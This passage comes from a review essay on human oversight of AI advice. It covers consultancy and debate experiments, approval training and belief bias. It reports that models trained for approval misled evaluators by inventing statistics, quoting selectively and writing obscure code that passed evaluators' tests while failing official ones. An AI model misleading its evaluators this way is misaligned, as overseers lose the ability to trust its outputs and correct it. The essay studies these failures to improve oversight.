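Twenty of those 72 people did not have to resist wrong advice, because GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. Another 40 got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both. The remaining 12 included four people who had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions may not work against a model that is consistently wrong.

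Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They moved less towards its original answer than the other participants did (1.07 compared with 1.60 in log-odds), and were more often right when that answer was wrong (p < 0.001). With about 96 such cases in each group, a p-value this small implies a gain of more than 20 percentage points. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and overall accuracy was not measurably better (73% compared with 69%).

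People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities on average (p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group deferring more confidently to a model that was usually right. When most answers are right, making people more sceptical can make their probabilities less accurate even if it helps them catch errors.

### Study 2: looking for evidence online

For the second study, the researchers replaced the conversation with a fixed answer and argument from GPT-4, so the model could not change its answer. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. The freelancers gave probabilities before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they read it, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

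One group also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. The list did not improve their final accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 74% for the group without it. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. However, their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

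Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found support for any part of GPT-4's argument may have counted it as support for the conclusion. Some of Chanda and colleagues' physicians may have done the same when they gave up a right answer because a cited passage seemed to support CORA.

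The web may also have misled them. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. If their mistakes were mostly on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, then their research led them to the wrong answer even though they had no reason to favour it. A test of confirmation bias has to compare people who have and have not seen the model's answer on the questions it got wrong. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, especially since their individual scores ranged from 50% to about 90%.

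The studies also can't isolate the effect of GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's arguments, because no group saw the answers without the arguments. People often accepted the models' own mistakes despite having time, money at stake and access to evidence, but the answers alone might have persuaded them.

### Does a model argue better for an answer it would give anyway?

Kenton and colleagues compared open and assigned consultancy directly, but with AI judges. They had Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. They counted a case as open consultancy when the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly.

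Judges were about equally accurate in the two forms of consultancy when the adviser defended the right answer. When it defended a wrong answer, they were less accurate if Gemini would have chosen that answer itself. Taken at face value, this means a model's own mistakes mislead people more than assigned wrong arguments do.

The researchers think the difference is because Gemini's own mistakes were on harder questions. Gemini was told which side to take in every argument, so being free to choose a side can't explain the difference. The judges were also language models and may have made the same mistakes as Gemini. One judge was Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, which would often have chosen the same wrong answer without reading an argument.

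Another experiment suggests that models are more persuasive when they argue for the position they would have chosen themselves. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their positions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept 145 questions on which the models gave consistent answers when the wording changed, then had the models argue both sides. All four won more often when defending the position they had originally given.

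The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, so the result does not show that people are more easily persuaded when a model argues for its own position. Haiku also chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, depending on the format, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that Haiku's own views influenced its decisions. If Haiku tended to agree with the models it was judging, they would win more often with their own positions even if they argued both sides equally well.

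When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it rated those that models made against their own positions as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no official right answers, so the experiment could not measure how often judges accepted errors.

### Which findings carry over

The available evidence shows no clear difference in how much the two kinds of error mislead human evaluators. The table compares studies that included a group who saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

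| Study | Wrong answers | Rise in acceptance of wrong answers with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | Chosen by the researchers | About 7 points |
| **Xu and colleagues** (laypeople, text) | The classifier's own, with a text written to defend them | 6.5 points |
| **Palod and colleagues** (one-sided explanation) | The model's own, with a text written to defend them | 3.8 points |
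| ***Show me the evidence*** (explained verdict) | The model's own | 4.0 points |

The estimates are too rough to show whether assigned arguments or natural mistakes mislead people more. Palod and colleagues' estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the tasks differed in much more than the source of the errors. Two of the studies also combined the methods by having a second model defend a mistake that the first had made naturally. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, explanations helped people correct a model's natural errors, which shows that the task and the content of the explanation can matter more than the source of the error.

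Inconsistencies help people avoid being misled in both kinds of experiment. Readers trusted Theta's prepared answers less when the explanation contradicted itself, and many of the people who overcame GPT-3.5's own errors did so by drawing out contradictions. This finding probably holds as long as models' mistakes still come with visible inconsistencies.

Overall accuracy does not carry over from one experiment to another, because it depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The same judgment can look like useful oversight or wasted effort depending on that error rate. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study were 4 percentage points less accurate than if they had accepted every answer. If they had behaved the same way with an adviser that was wrong half the time, they would have been right about 60% of the time, 10 points better than if they had accepted everything.

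This also affects the usual comparison between consultancy and debate. Judges tend to do better with debate, but mostly in experiments where the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy to beat.

### What a direct comparison would need

The main challenge is to separate the source of an error from the difficulty of the question. Researchers could ask a model the same questions many times and keep those it answers correctly only some of the time. Each question would then have a right answer and a wrong answer that the model gave on its own, and researchers could instruct the model to defend each one. Human evaluators would see one version per question, and some would see only the answer.

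If people accepted natural and assigned errors equally often, experimenters could keep using assigned ones with more confidence. If people accepted natural errors more often, but only when they saw the explanations, the model would seem to argue better for its own mistakes.

To measure the effect of suspicion separately, researchers should also vary how often the adviser is wrong and tell participants the rate. They should use the model's texts without selecting or editing them, since doing so would give an advantage to whichever kind of error they worked on more.

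Such an experiment would need about 4,600 verdicts on wrong answers, or about 1,140 in each of four groups, to detect whether explanations have an effect 7 points larger for natural errors than for assigned ones. That is twice as many per group as it takes to detect a 7-point effect on its own. The results would also apply only to questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it produces no right answer of its own to compare, and those may be the mistakes its explanations support most consistently.

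## Do wrong answers become more convincing as models improve?

A new model can make fewer mistakes than its predecessor, but those it makes can be harder to notice. This may be because it argues better for whatever it says. Its developers may also have trained it on people's approval, which rewards answers that look right, or someone may have tuned its arguments to persuade. The cause matters because a more capable model usually gives more right answers too, whereas training for approval or persuasion doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

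Researchers can't tell how convincing wrong answers have become just by comparing the false acceptance rates for an old model and a new one. The newer model's errors may be on harder questions, and people may check its answers less because it is usually right.

### Stronger advisers

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied judges who know less than their advisers. The judges answered reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Each question had the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. In consultancy, a model defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and could support it with quotations. A program marked the quotations that really came from the story.

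The researchers varied the consultants' strength by using different language models and by "best-of-N" sampling, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the one it rates most persuasive. As consultants became more persuasive, the judge agreed with them more often and became less accurate. However, the judge in this test was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, so the result doesn't show how people would respond.

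Part of the decline in judges' accuracy is arithmetic. When half the consultants are wrong, a judge who agrees with 90% of them must be accepting at least 80% of the wrong answers, so she can be right at most 60% of the time. As her agreement rate approaches 100%, her accuracy approaches 50%.

But selection also helped wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the models good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

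The table shows how accurate people and language models were as judges when GPT-4-Turbo was the adviser and a second model picked the best of 16 arguments.

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| **Language model** | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With a consultant, GPT-4-Turbo was barely better than chance, while people were right more than three quarters of the time. The decline in its accuracy may therefore be weak evidence of how people would respond to stronger consultants.

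The best evidence on people comes from a smaller experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which human judges gave 519 verdicts after reading arguments by GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.1. Both of these weaker models were much less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5's arguments, like GPT-4-Turbo's, were each the best of 16, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the model's ability.

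The evidence is that the gap in people's accuracy between consultants defending right answers and consultants defending wrong ones was smaller with the weaker model. This gap equals H + F − 1, where H is the rate at which people accepted right answers and F is the rate at which they accepted wrong ones. It grows whenever people agree more, whether the answer is right or wrong. The comparison therefore suggests that people agreed more readily with the stronger model, but not that they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two experiments also used different questions.

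In debate, by contrast, language-model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and human judges were more accurate when the debaters were GPT-4-Turbo than when they were weaker models.

The researchers also read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending a wrong answer. The consultant often quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that disproved it, and the judge could not tell whether contrary passages existed. In another 14%, the judge sided with the consultant even though it offered no plausible evidence.

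This resembles the omissions that most participants in Park and colleagues' study missed, and it may become more common as models improve. In the debates, GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than weaker models did, so checking whether a quotation is real would expose fewer of its bad arguments.

### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training models for approval, and used human evaluators for all their main results. They trained two small models, each with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). One, Meta's Llama 2, chose between two answers to a reading question and argued for its choice. The other, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs to solve problems it was given.

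The researchers trained Llama 2 separately with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments in Khan's experiments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two models.

For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests supplied with each problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, writing 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

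Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words), too long to read carefully in that time. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

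| | Reading, trained on verdicts | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False acceptance before training** | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| **False acceptance after training** | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| **Rise in outputs accepted** | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| **Rise in mistaken verdicts** | 15.6 points | 7.4 points | 14.4 points |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. The false acceptance rates in the table cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain why those rates increased.

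The last two rows show more than a general increase in people's willingness to accept outputs. Accepting one more wrong output raises both rows, while accepting one more right output raises the first and lowers the second. If the share of correct outputs had stayed the same, accepted wrong outputs would have risen by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points as a share of all outputs. Accepted right outputs would have fallen by 5 points in the first case, risen by 1 in the second and stayed level in the third.

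Almost all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs, and the evaluators seem to have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

The evaluators were still trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading comparison, for 76% in the second, and for nine of the ten programmers. The average increase was statistically significant in all three comparisons, though only just for the programs (p = 0.049).

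### What the evaluators noticed, and what they missed

Wen and colleagues compared the outputs with the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts. Before training, Llama 2's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One defended answer A at first but ended up supporting B, and an evaluator noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent, so evaluators lost a clue that had helped people reject wrong answers in several other experiments.

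Llama 2 invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. In a question about moving funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, the trained model made up statistics on the economic benefits. An evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases, the trained model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, or made a subtle mistake about cause and effect.

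The programs misled evaluators even though no explanation came with them. Evaluators often looked first for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. It also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them.

One pair of programs shows how this could make a worse program look better. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the problem's official tests, but its clear layout let evaluators find the mistake. The program written after training passed only 26.8%, but it was hard to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote.

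These examples illustrate the tactics but don't show how common each one was. The researchers also did not test each tactic separately, so the experiment cannot show whether consistency, invented evidence or something else raised acceptance the most.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch wrong programs automatically, with a detector based on the model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. Detectors, like human evaluators, may respond differently to errors that researchers plant and errors that arise in training.

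### Does ordinary training have this effect?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After reviewing the code and experiments, they argue that major bugs may account for much of the result by making the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

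In their own check, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. They took the improvement as a sign that their training code worked. But in this check Llama 2 learned from the correct answers instead of a reward model, so the check would not have revealed a fault in how the researchers built or used the reward models.

Even if Chandna and colleagues are right about the bugs, evaluators did accept more wrong outputs after the training, so the experiment still shows that a model can become more misleading without becoming more accurate. But it would no longer show that ordinary training has this effect, which was its main claim. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one experiment, so the other results are in doubt but not refuted.

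*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate but less direct evidence. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On questions that tested political neutrality, the same training made vague "weasel words" about 10% more frequent and empty rhetoric about 6% more frequent. Unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements) each increased by about 4%. These figures measure misleading language, so they don't show whether people accepted more wrong answers.

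Training on approval could plausibly make errors more convincing, but the only experiment covered here that measured this with human evaluators is now disputed.

### Models that set out to persuade

Newer models can be very persuasive when someone instructs them to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed a policy by text with either a human or an AI system. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The AI systems included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

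People rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters moved these ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a human's, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

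The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit, compared with about 12 with it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

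This last finding is the study's most relevant to wrong answers. If people seldom notice false claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, an evaluator with three minutes may not notice them in a long explanation either. But these participants were not trying to find errors or being paid to find them.

The study measured opinions on policy questions, which have no agreed right answer, and, in one experiment, donations to charity, so it did not measure whether people accept wrong answers. It also compared AI with people, not older models with newer ones, so it can't show that persuasiveness rises as models become more capable.

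The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading matters less for evaluators, whose verdicts count as soon as they give them.

A persuasive argument may still be a poor one. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Thousands of online participants read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater. All nine AI set-ups ranked above every human.

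The researchers also had a program decide who won each debate under a formal theory of argument. The AI set-ups ranked much lower by this measure, and the students were competitive with them. Adding components to the models, such as a step that picked the most persuasive sentences, widened the gap between the two rankings.

The formal ranking depends on a model's willingness to concede as well as its logic. A debate ended early only when one side conceded the opponent's claim or withdrew its own, and unfinished debates counted as draws, so a model that conceded too easily would rank low even if its arguments were sound. The readers also agreed only weakly about which excerpts were more persuasive. Like Hackenburg's study, this one did not measure whether people accept wrong answers, because the political questions had no official right answer.

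### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

Even if a better model's errors are more convincing, people could still accept fewer of them in total. The next table uses invented figures in which accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, while the false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 70%.

| Per 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers** | 200 | 50 |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 80 | 35 |
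| **Wrong answers caught** | 120 | 15 |

Accepted errors fall from 8% of all answers to 3.5%, so someone who relies on the newer model acts on fewer wrong answers. If people accept 70% of its wrong answers, the newer model leads to fewer accepted errors as long as it is right more than about 89% of the time. If it is right more than 92% of the time, it leads to fewer accepted errors even if people accept every answer.

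The benefit depends only on the gain in accuracy. Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing but barely more accurate, so accepted errors could only increase. The total number of accepted errors can also rise if people use the newer model more. In the invented example, people would accept as many errors as before if they asked roughly 2.3 times as many questions. They may also trust the newer model with questions where a mistake does more harm.

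Training on evaluators' verdicts would become less effective even as users benefit. If evaluators accept 90% of right answers from either model, the reward gap between right and wrong answers, H − F, shrinks from 0.5 for the older model to 0.2 for the newer one. The newer model makes fewer errors, but the verdicts provide a much weaker signal for correcting those that remain.

The evaluator also gains less from checking, since she now catches 15 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 120. If she accepted every answer without checking, she would let through all 50 of the newer model's errors, which is still fewer than the 80 she accepted from the older model.

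## Do evaluators accept wrong rationales more readily when these fit their beliefs?

How convincing an argument seems also depends on what the reader already believes. Evaluators may skim the reasons for an answer they think is right and look for flaws in the reasons for one they think is wrong. Psychologists documented both habits long before language models existed. Wrong explanations can confirm people's mistakes, but in the most detailed experiment on AI arguments and prior beliefs, they also led many people to abandon correct answers.

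### Believable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether people can judge an argument's logic separately from their belief in its conclusion. One of the test arguments, slightly reworded, was that nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because both would still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. They do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which people find hard to believe.

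Twenty-four students each read four short passages containing such arguments. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often they said it did.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 92% | 46% |
| **Invalid argument** | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, students accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones (92% of the time), an effect called belief bias. In two further experiments, with 64 and 32 people, they accepted these invalid arguments about two thirds of the time, so 92% is probably too high. They accepted invalid arguments far less often when the conclusion was unbelievable (13% and 6%). *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) later found that people were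 slower and less accurate when an argument's logic conflicted with the believability of its conclusion.

In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations. People may check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. In that second case, a student who accepted the cigarette argument may only have meant that the conclusion was compatible with the premises.

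The first explanation is more worrying for AI oversight, because people would then overlook bad reasons for any answer they already found plausible. But unlike these students, an evaluator usually has to decide whether the answer is right. If she knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, she should accept that answer even if the argument for it is poor. Belief bias leads her to a wrong verdict only if her belief is false.

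### Evidence for one's own side

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave two invented studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found a deterrent effect an average of 1.4 and the other −1.8. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1, respectively. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so the quality of the methods can't explain the difference.

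After reading only the result of the study they disagreed with, both groups said their views had moved slightly towards it. They then read about the study's methods, critics' objections and the replies, and said their views had moved away from the result. The extra text seems to have given them grounds for dismissing it.

The students estimated how much their own views had changed, which people may do badly. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao found that mixed evidence sometimes, but not often, makes moderate views more extreme. The lopsided ratings are better established, since Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found them across four studies and two controversial issues.

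Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. Similar scrutiny may explain why Park and colleagues' participants reported more errors in a model's reasoning when they disagreed with its verdict.

It is sometimes reasonable to check an argument more carefully because its conclusion conflicts with what one believes. If a calculation gives the length of a familiar bridge as 900 kilometres, a reader has good reason to look for a mistake. The extra scrutiny becomes a problem when the reader's belief is poorly founded, or when she accepts equally weak arguments because she likes their conclusions.

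### Three influences on a verdict

An evaluator's views can affect her verdict in three ways, which studies of "confirmation bias" often measure together. She may already have an opinion about the claim, or she may believe that the AI is usually right, and neither of these is a bias in itself. She may also be biased in how she weighs reasons, giving them more weight when they support her opinion than when they oppose it.

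Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how they combine. If the AI's verdict and its reasons provide separate evidence, then:

odds after = odds before × weight of the verdict × weight of the reasons

Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that a claim is true (odds of 19 to 1) and thinks the AI is right nine times out of ten, whether a claim is true or false. Leaving aside the AI's reasons for now, she multiplies her odds by 9 if it calls the claim true, which raises them to 171 to 1. If it calls the claim false, she divides them by 9, which leaves about 2 to 1, so she still thinks the claim is probably true.

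She therefore accepts the AI's verdict when it agrees with her and rejects it when it doesn't, even though she gives it the same weight both times. If she has good grounds for being 95% sure, this is what she should do. She would be biased if an argument for her opinion tripled her odds but an equally good argument against it reduced them by only a third.

To measure this bias, researchers need to record what people believed beforehand and include a group that sees the AI's verdict without its reasons. They could then compare how much the reasons increase acceptance of the verdict among people who already agreed with it and among people who did not. Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines recorded participants' first ratings and had a group that saw only the verdicts, so its data could support such a test. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew little about the subjects but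 knew that the model was usually right, so much of their deference could have come from that belief.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptical judges, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones.

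Each judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In consultancy, GPT-4o then argued for an assigned answer over three rounds, and the judge could question it. The assigned answer was wrong about half the time. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. The researchers gave the models web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the wrong answers, but judges could not consult the sources themselves. There were 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debates, averaging about 11 minutes.

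The table shows accuracy before and after each session. "Agreed" means that the consultant argued for the judge's first answer.

| | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultant agreed** | 60.0% → 61.3% | 61.3% → 59.5% | 58.8% → 63.2% |
| **Consultant disagreed** | 62.8% → 58.7% | 65.5% → 52.6% | 59.8% → 65.4% |
| **Debate** | 63.2% → 70.1% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

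A consultant who disagreed with the judges lowered their accuracy by about 4 points overall and by 13 points among mainstream judges. Accuracy would hardly have changed if people simply accepted arguments that fit their beliefs and resisted the rest. The next table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how often judges ended up with the consultant's answer.

| Consultant's answer | Same as judge's first answer | Different from judge's first answer |
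|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 121 of 135 (90%) | 62 of 83 (75%) |
| **Wrong** | 73 of 90 (81%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |

Judges accepted wrong arguments more often when the arguments agreed with their first answer (81% compared with 51%). This 30-point gap is not evidence of bias, because judges who ignored the consultant and always kept their first answers would have produced a gap of 100 points.

The consultant's advice probably did most of its harm in the 71 cases in the bottom right corner, where a judge began with the right answer and switched to a wrong one. In the 73 cases beside them, the judge was wrong from the start and might well have stayed wrong without any advice. The study had no group that answered twice without a consultant, so nobody knows how many of those judges would have corrected themselves.

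Judges switched to the consultant's answer in 133 of the 223 sessions where it disagreed with them (60%), although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist. Judges switched more often when the consultant was right (75%) than when it was wrong (51%). Accuracy still fell because more judges had started with the right answer than with a wrong one.

When the consultant disagreed with a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in 46 of 76 cases (61%) and sceptics in 25 of 64 (39%). The two groups were about equally willing to switch when the consultant was right. Sceptics may have been more alert to poor arguments, or the difference may be due to chance. The researchers' own analysis of all consultancy sessions found no significant difference in the two groups' final accuracy (p = 0.11).

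General views about COVID-19 were also a poor guide to the individual claims. Mainstream judges' first answers were right only about 64% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. Someone who thinks masks work might reject the true claim about cloth masks because it sounds like criticism of masks. The tables therefore show whether an argument fitted a judge's first answer, which may have been little more than a guess, not whether it fitted her wider views.

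More confident judges were less likely to give up a right answer. In consultancy, judges with confidence below 40 gave up 40.7% of their right answers, while those above 70 gave up 26.7%. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since it takes stronger evidence to overturn a firmer belief. Mainstream judges who started and finished with a wrong answer also became more confident, by about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

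Final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges but only 5 for sceptics, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

However, practice and selection could both have improved the debate results. Every judge did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate in the debates, but the selected judges may have been better at evaluating arguments without knowing much more beforehand.

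### First answers in other recent experiments

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues report a much larger difference between recommendations that agreed with people's judgments and those that disagreed in *What's the Difference?* (2026). They asked 81 people to choose one of three diagnoses for a described patient, then played them a spoken recommendation with a short explanation. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of trials where it confirmed it.

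People have no reason to change their minds when a second opinion matches their own, so keeping their answer need not show the strong confirmation bias that the researchers report. The 45.7% figure suggests that people were quite willing to listen to disagreement. The researchers didn't designate any diagnosis as correct, so the study can't show whether changing or keeping an answer was a mistake.

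Participants' confidence rose when the AI agreed with them and barely changed when it disagreed. This is weak evidence that they discounted unwelcome advice, because they rated their confidence in their final diagnosis, and nearly half of those who heard disagreement had switched to the AI's. Their confidence in the new diagnosis is a poor measure of how seriously they took the challenge to their original one.

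*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also found that AI responses often persuaded participants who had disagreed with them. Participants reversed their position to match the AI's in 21.0% of all cases, and weakened their belief without reversing it in only 9.0%. In another 28.7%, the AI agreed with them and their belief became stronger.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Their second estimates were closer to the AI's when it had made an error similar to their own earlier one. The AI may have confirmed their mistakes, but an expert who ignored it and made the same estimate twice would produce the same pattern.

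Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which almost no physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it. These cases made up two thirds of all errors. Most of those physicians would presumably have been wrong without the AI too, so its agreement did harm mainly by discouraging them from reconsidering. The closest evidence on explanations is a study by Wysocki and colleagues, which the same paper summarizes. Participants deciding whether to hospitalize cancer patients with COVID-19 used the AI's explanations to justify their first decision, but kept that decision when the explanations contradicted it.

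Deferring to an AI because it is usually right can be a good policy. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with the AI's reading of an ear image in 499 of 1,300 assessments and then accepted its diagnosis in 79.2% of those cases. They were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted it but only 31.7% of the time when they rejected it, so they would have done better to trust it more.

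People's experience with AI also affects how much they defer to it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong advice misled people who had used AI before less often than people who had not (32.3% compared with 40.2%). But the experienced users also corrected their own mistakes slightly less often when the AI was right (47.1% compared with 51.0%). So at least part of the difference seems to come from general caution towards AI rather than a better ability to spot bad explanations.

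People also tend to defer less when they are confident in their own answer. In Cohen and colleagues' study of 27 students solving visual puzzles, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. A student with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. This held after the researchers accounted for whether the student and the AI were right, so confident students were less likely to switch even when they were wrong.

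Schemmer and colleagues are concerned that people stick to an answer once they have committed to it. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* provides some evidence for this. It reports that clinicians tended to keep the diagnoses they had made before using a model, and suggests that the study's two-stage design may have strengthened this tendency.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten suggestions, and again after reading its reasoning. When the right disease was missing from the suggestions, physicians often failed to improve or got worse. This order could have separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the suggestions. But the researchers counted a physician as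 improved if either the second or the third diagnosis was right, so this measure cannot show what the reasoning added.

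## Does a critique or counterargument restore accuracy?

An adviser who defends a wrong answer can leave out whatever disproves it, but an opponent who wants to win has a reason to bring it up. Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on this idea in 2018 when they proposed training AI systems through debate. If a system is rewarded for winning and its opponent can expose any false claim, telling the truth should be its best strategy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) state in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

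The condition could fail if the refutation sounds no better than the lie, as with the two texts about Joe Torre. It could also fail if the honest adviser misses the best objection, or if the dishonest one makes accusations too.

In consultancy, a judge who believes everything she hears will accept every wrong answer from her single adviser. In a debate, two advisers disagree and she has to choose between them, so her readiness to accept answers can't favour either side. As long as the right answer is equally likely to come from either adviser, accuracy in a debate measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy in consultancy also depends on how readily she accepts answers, so part of any advantage for debate may come just from removing her tendency to agree.

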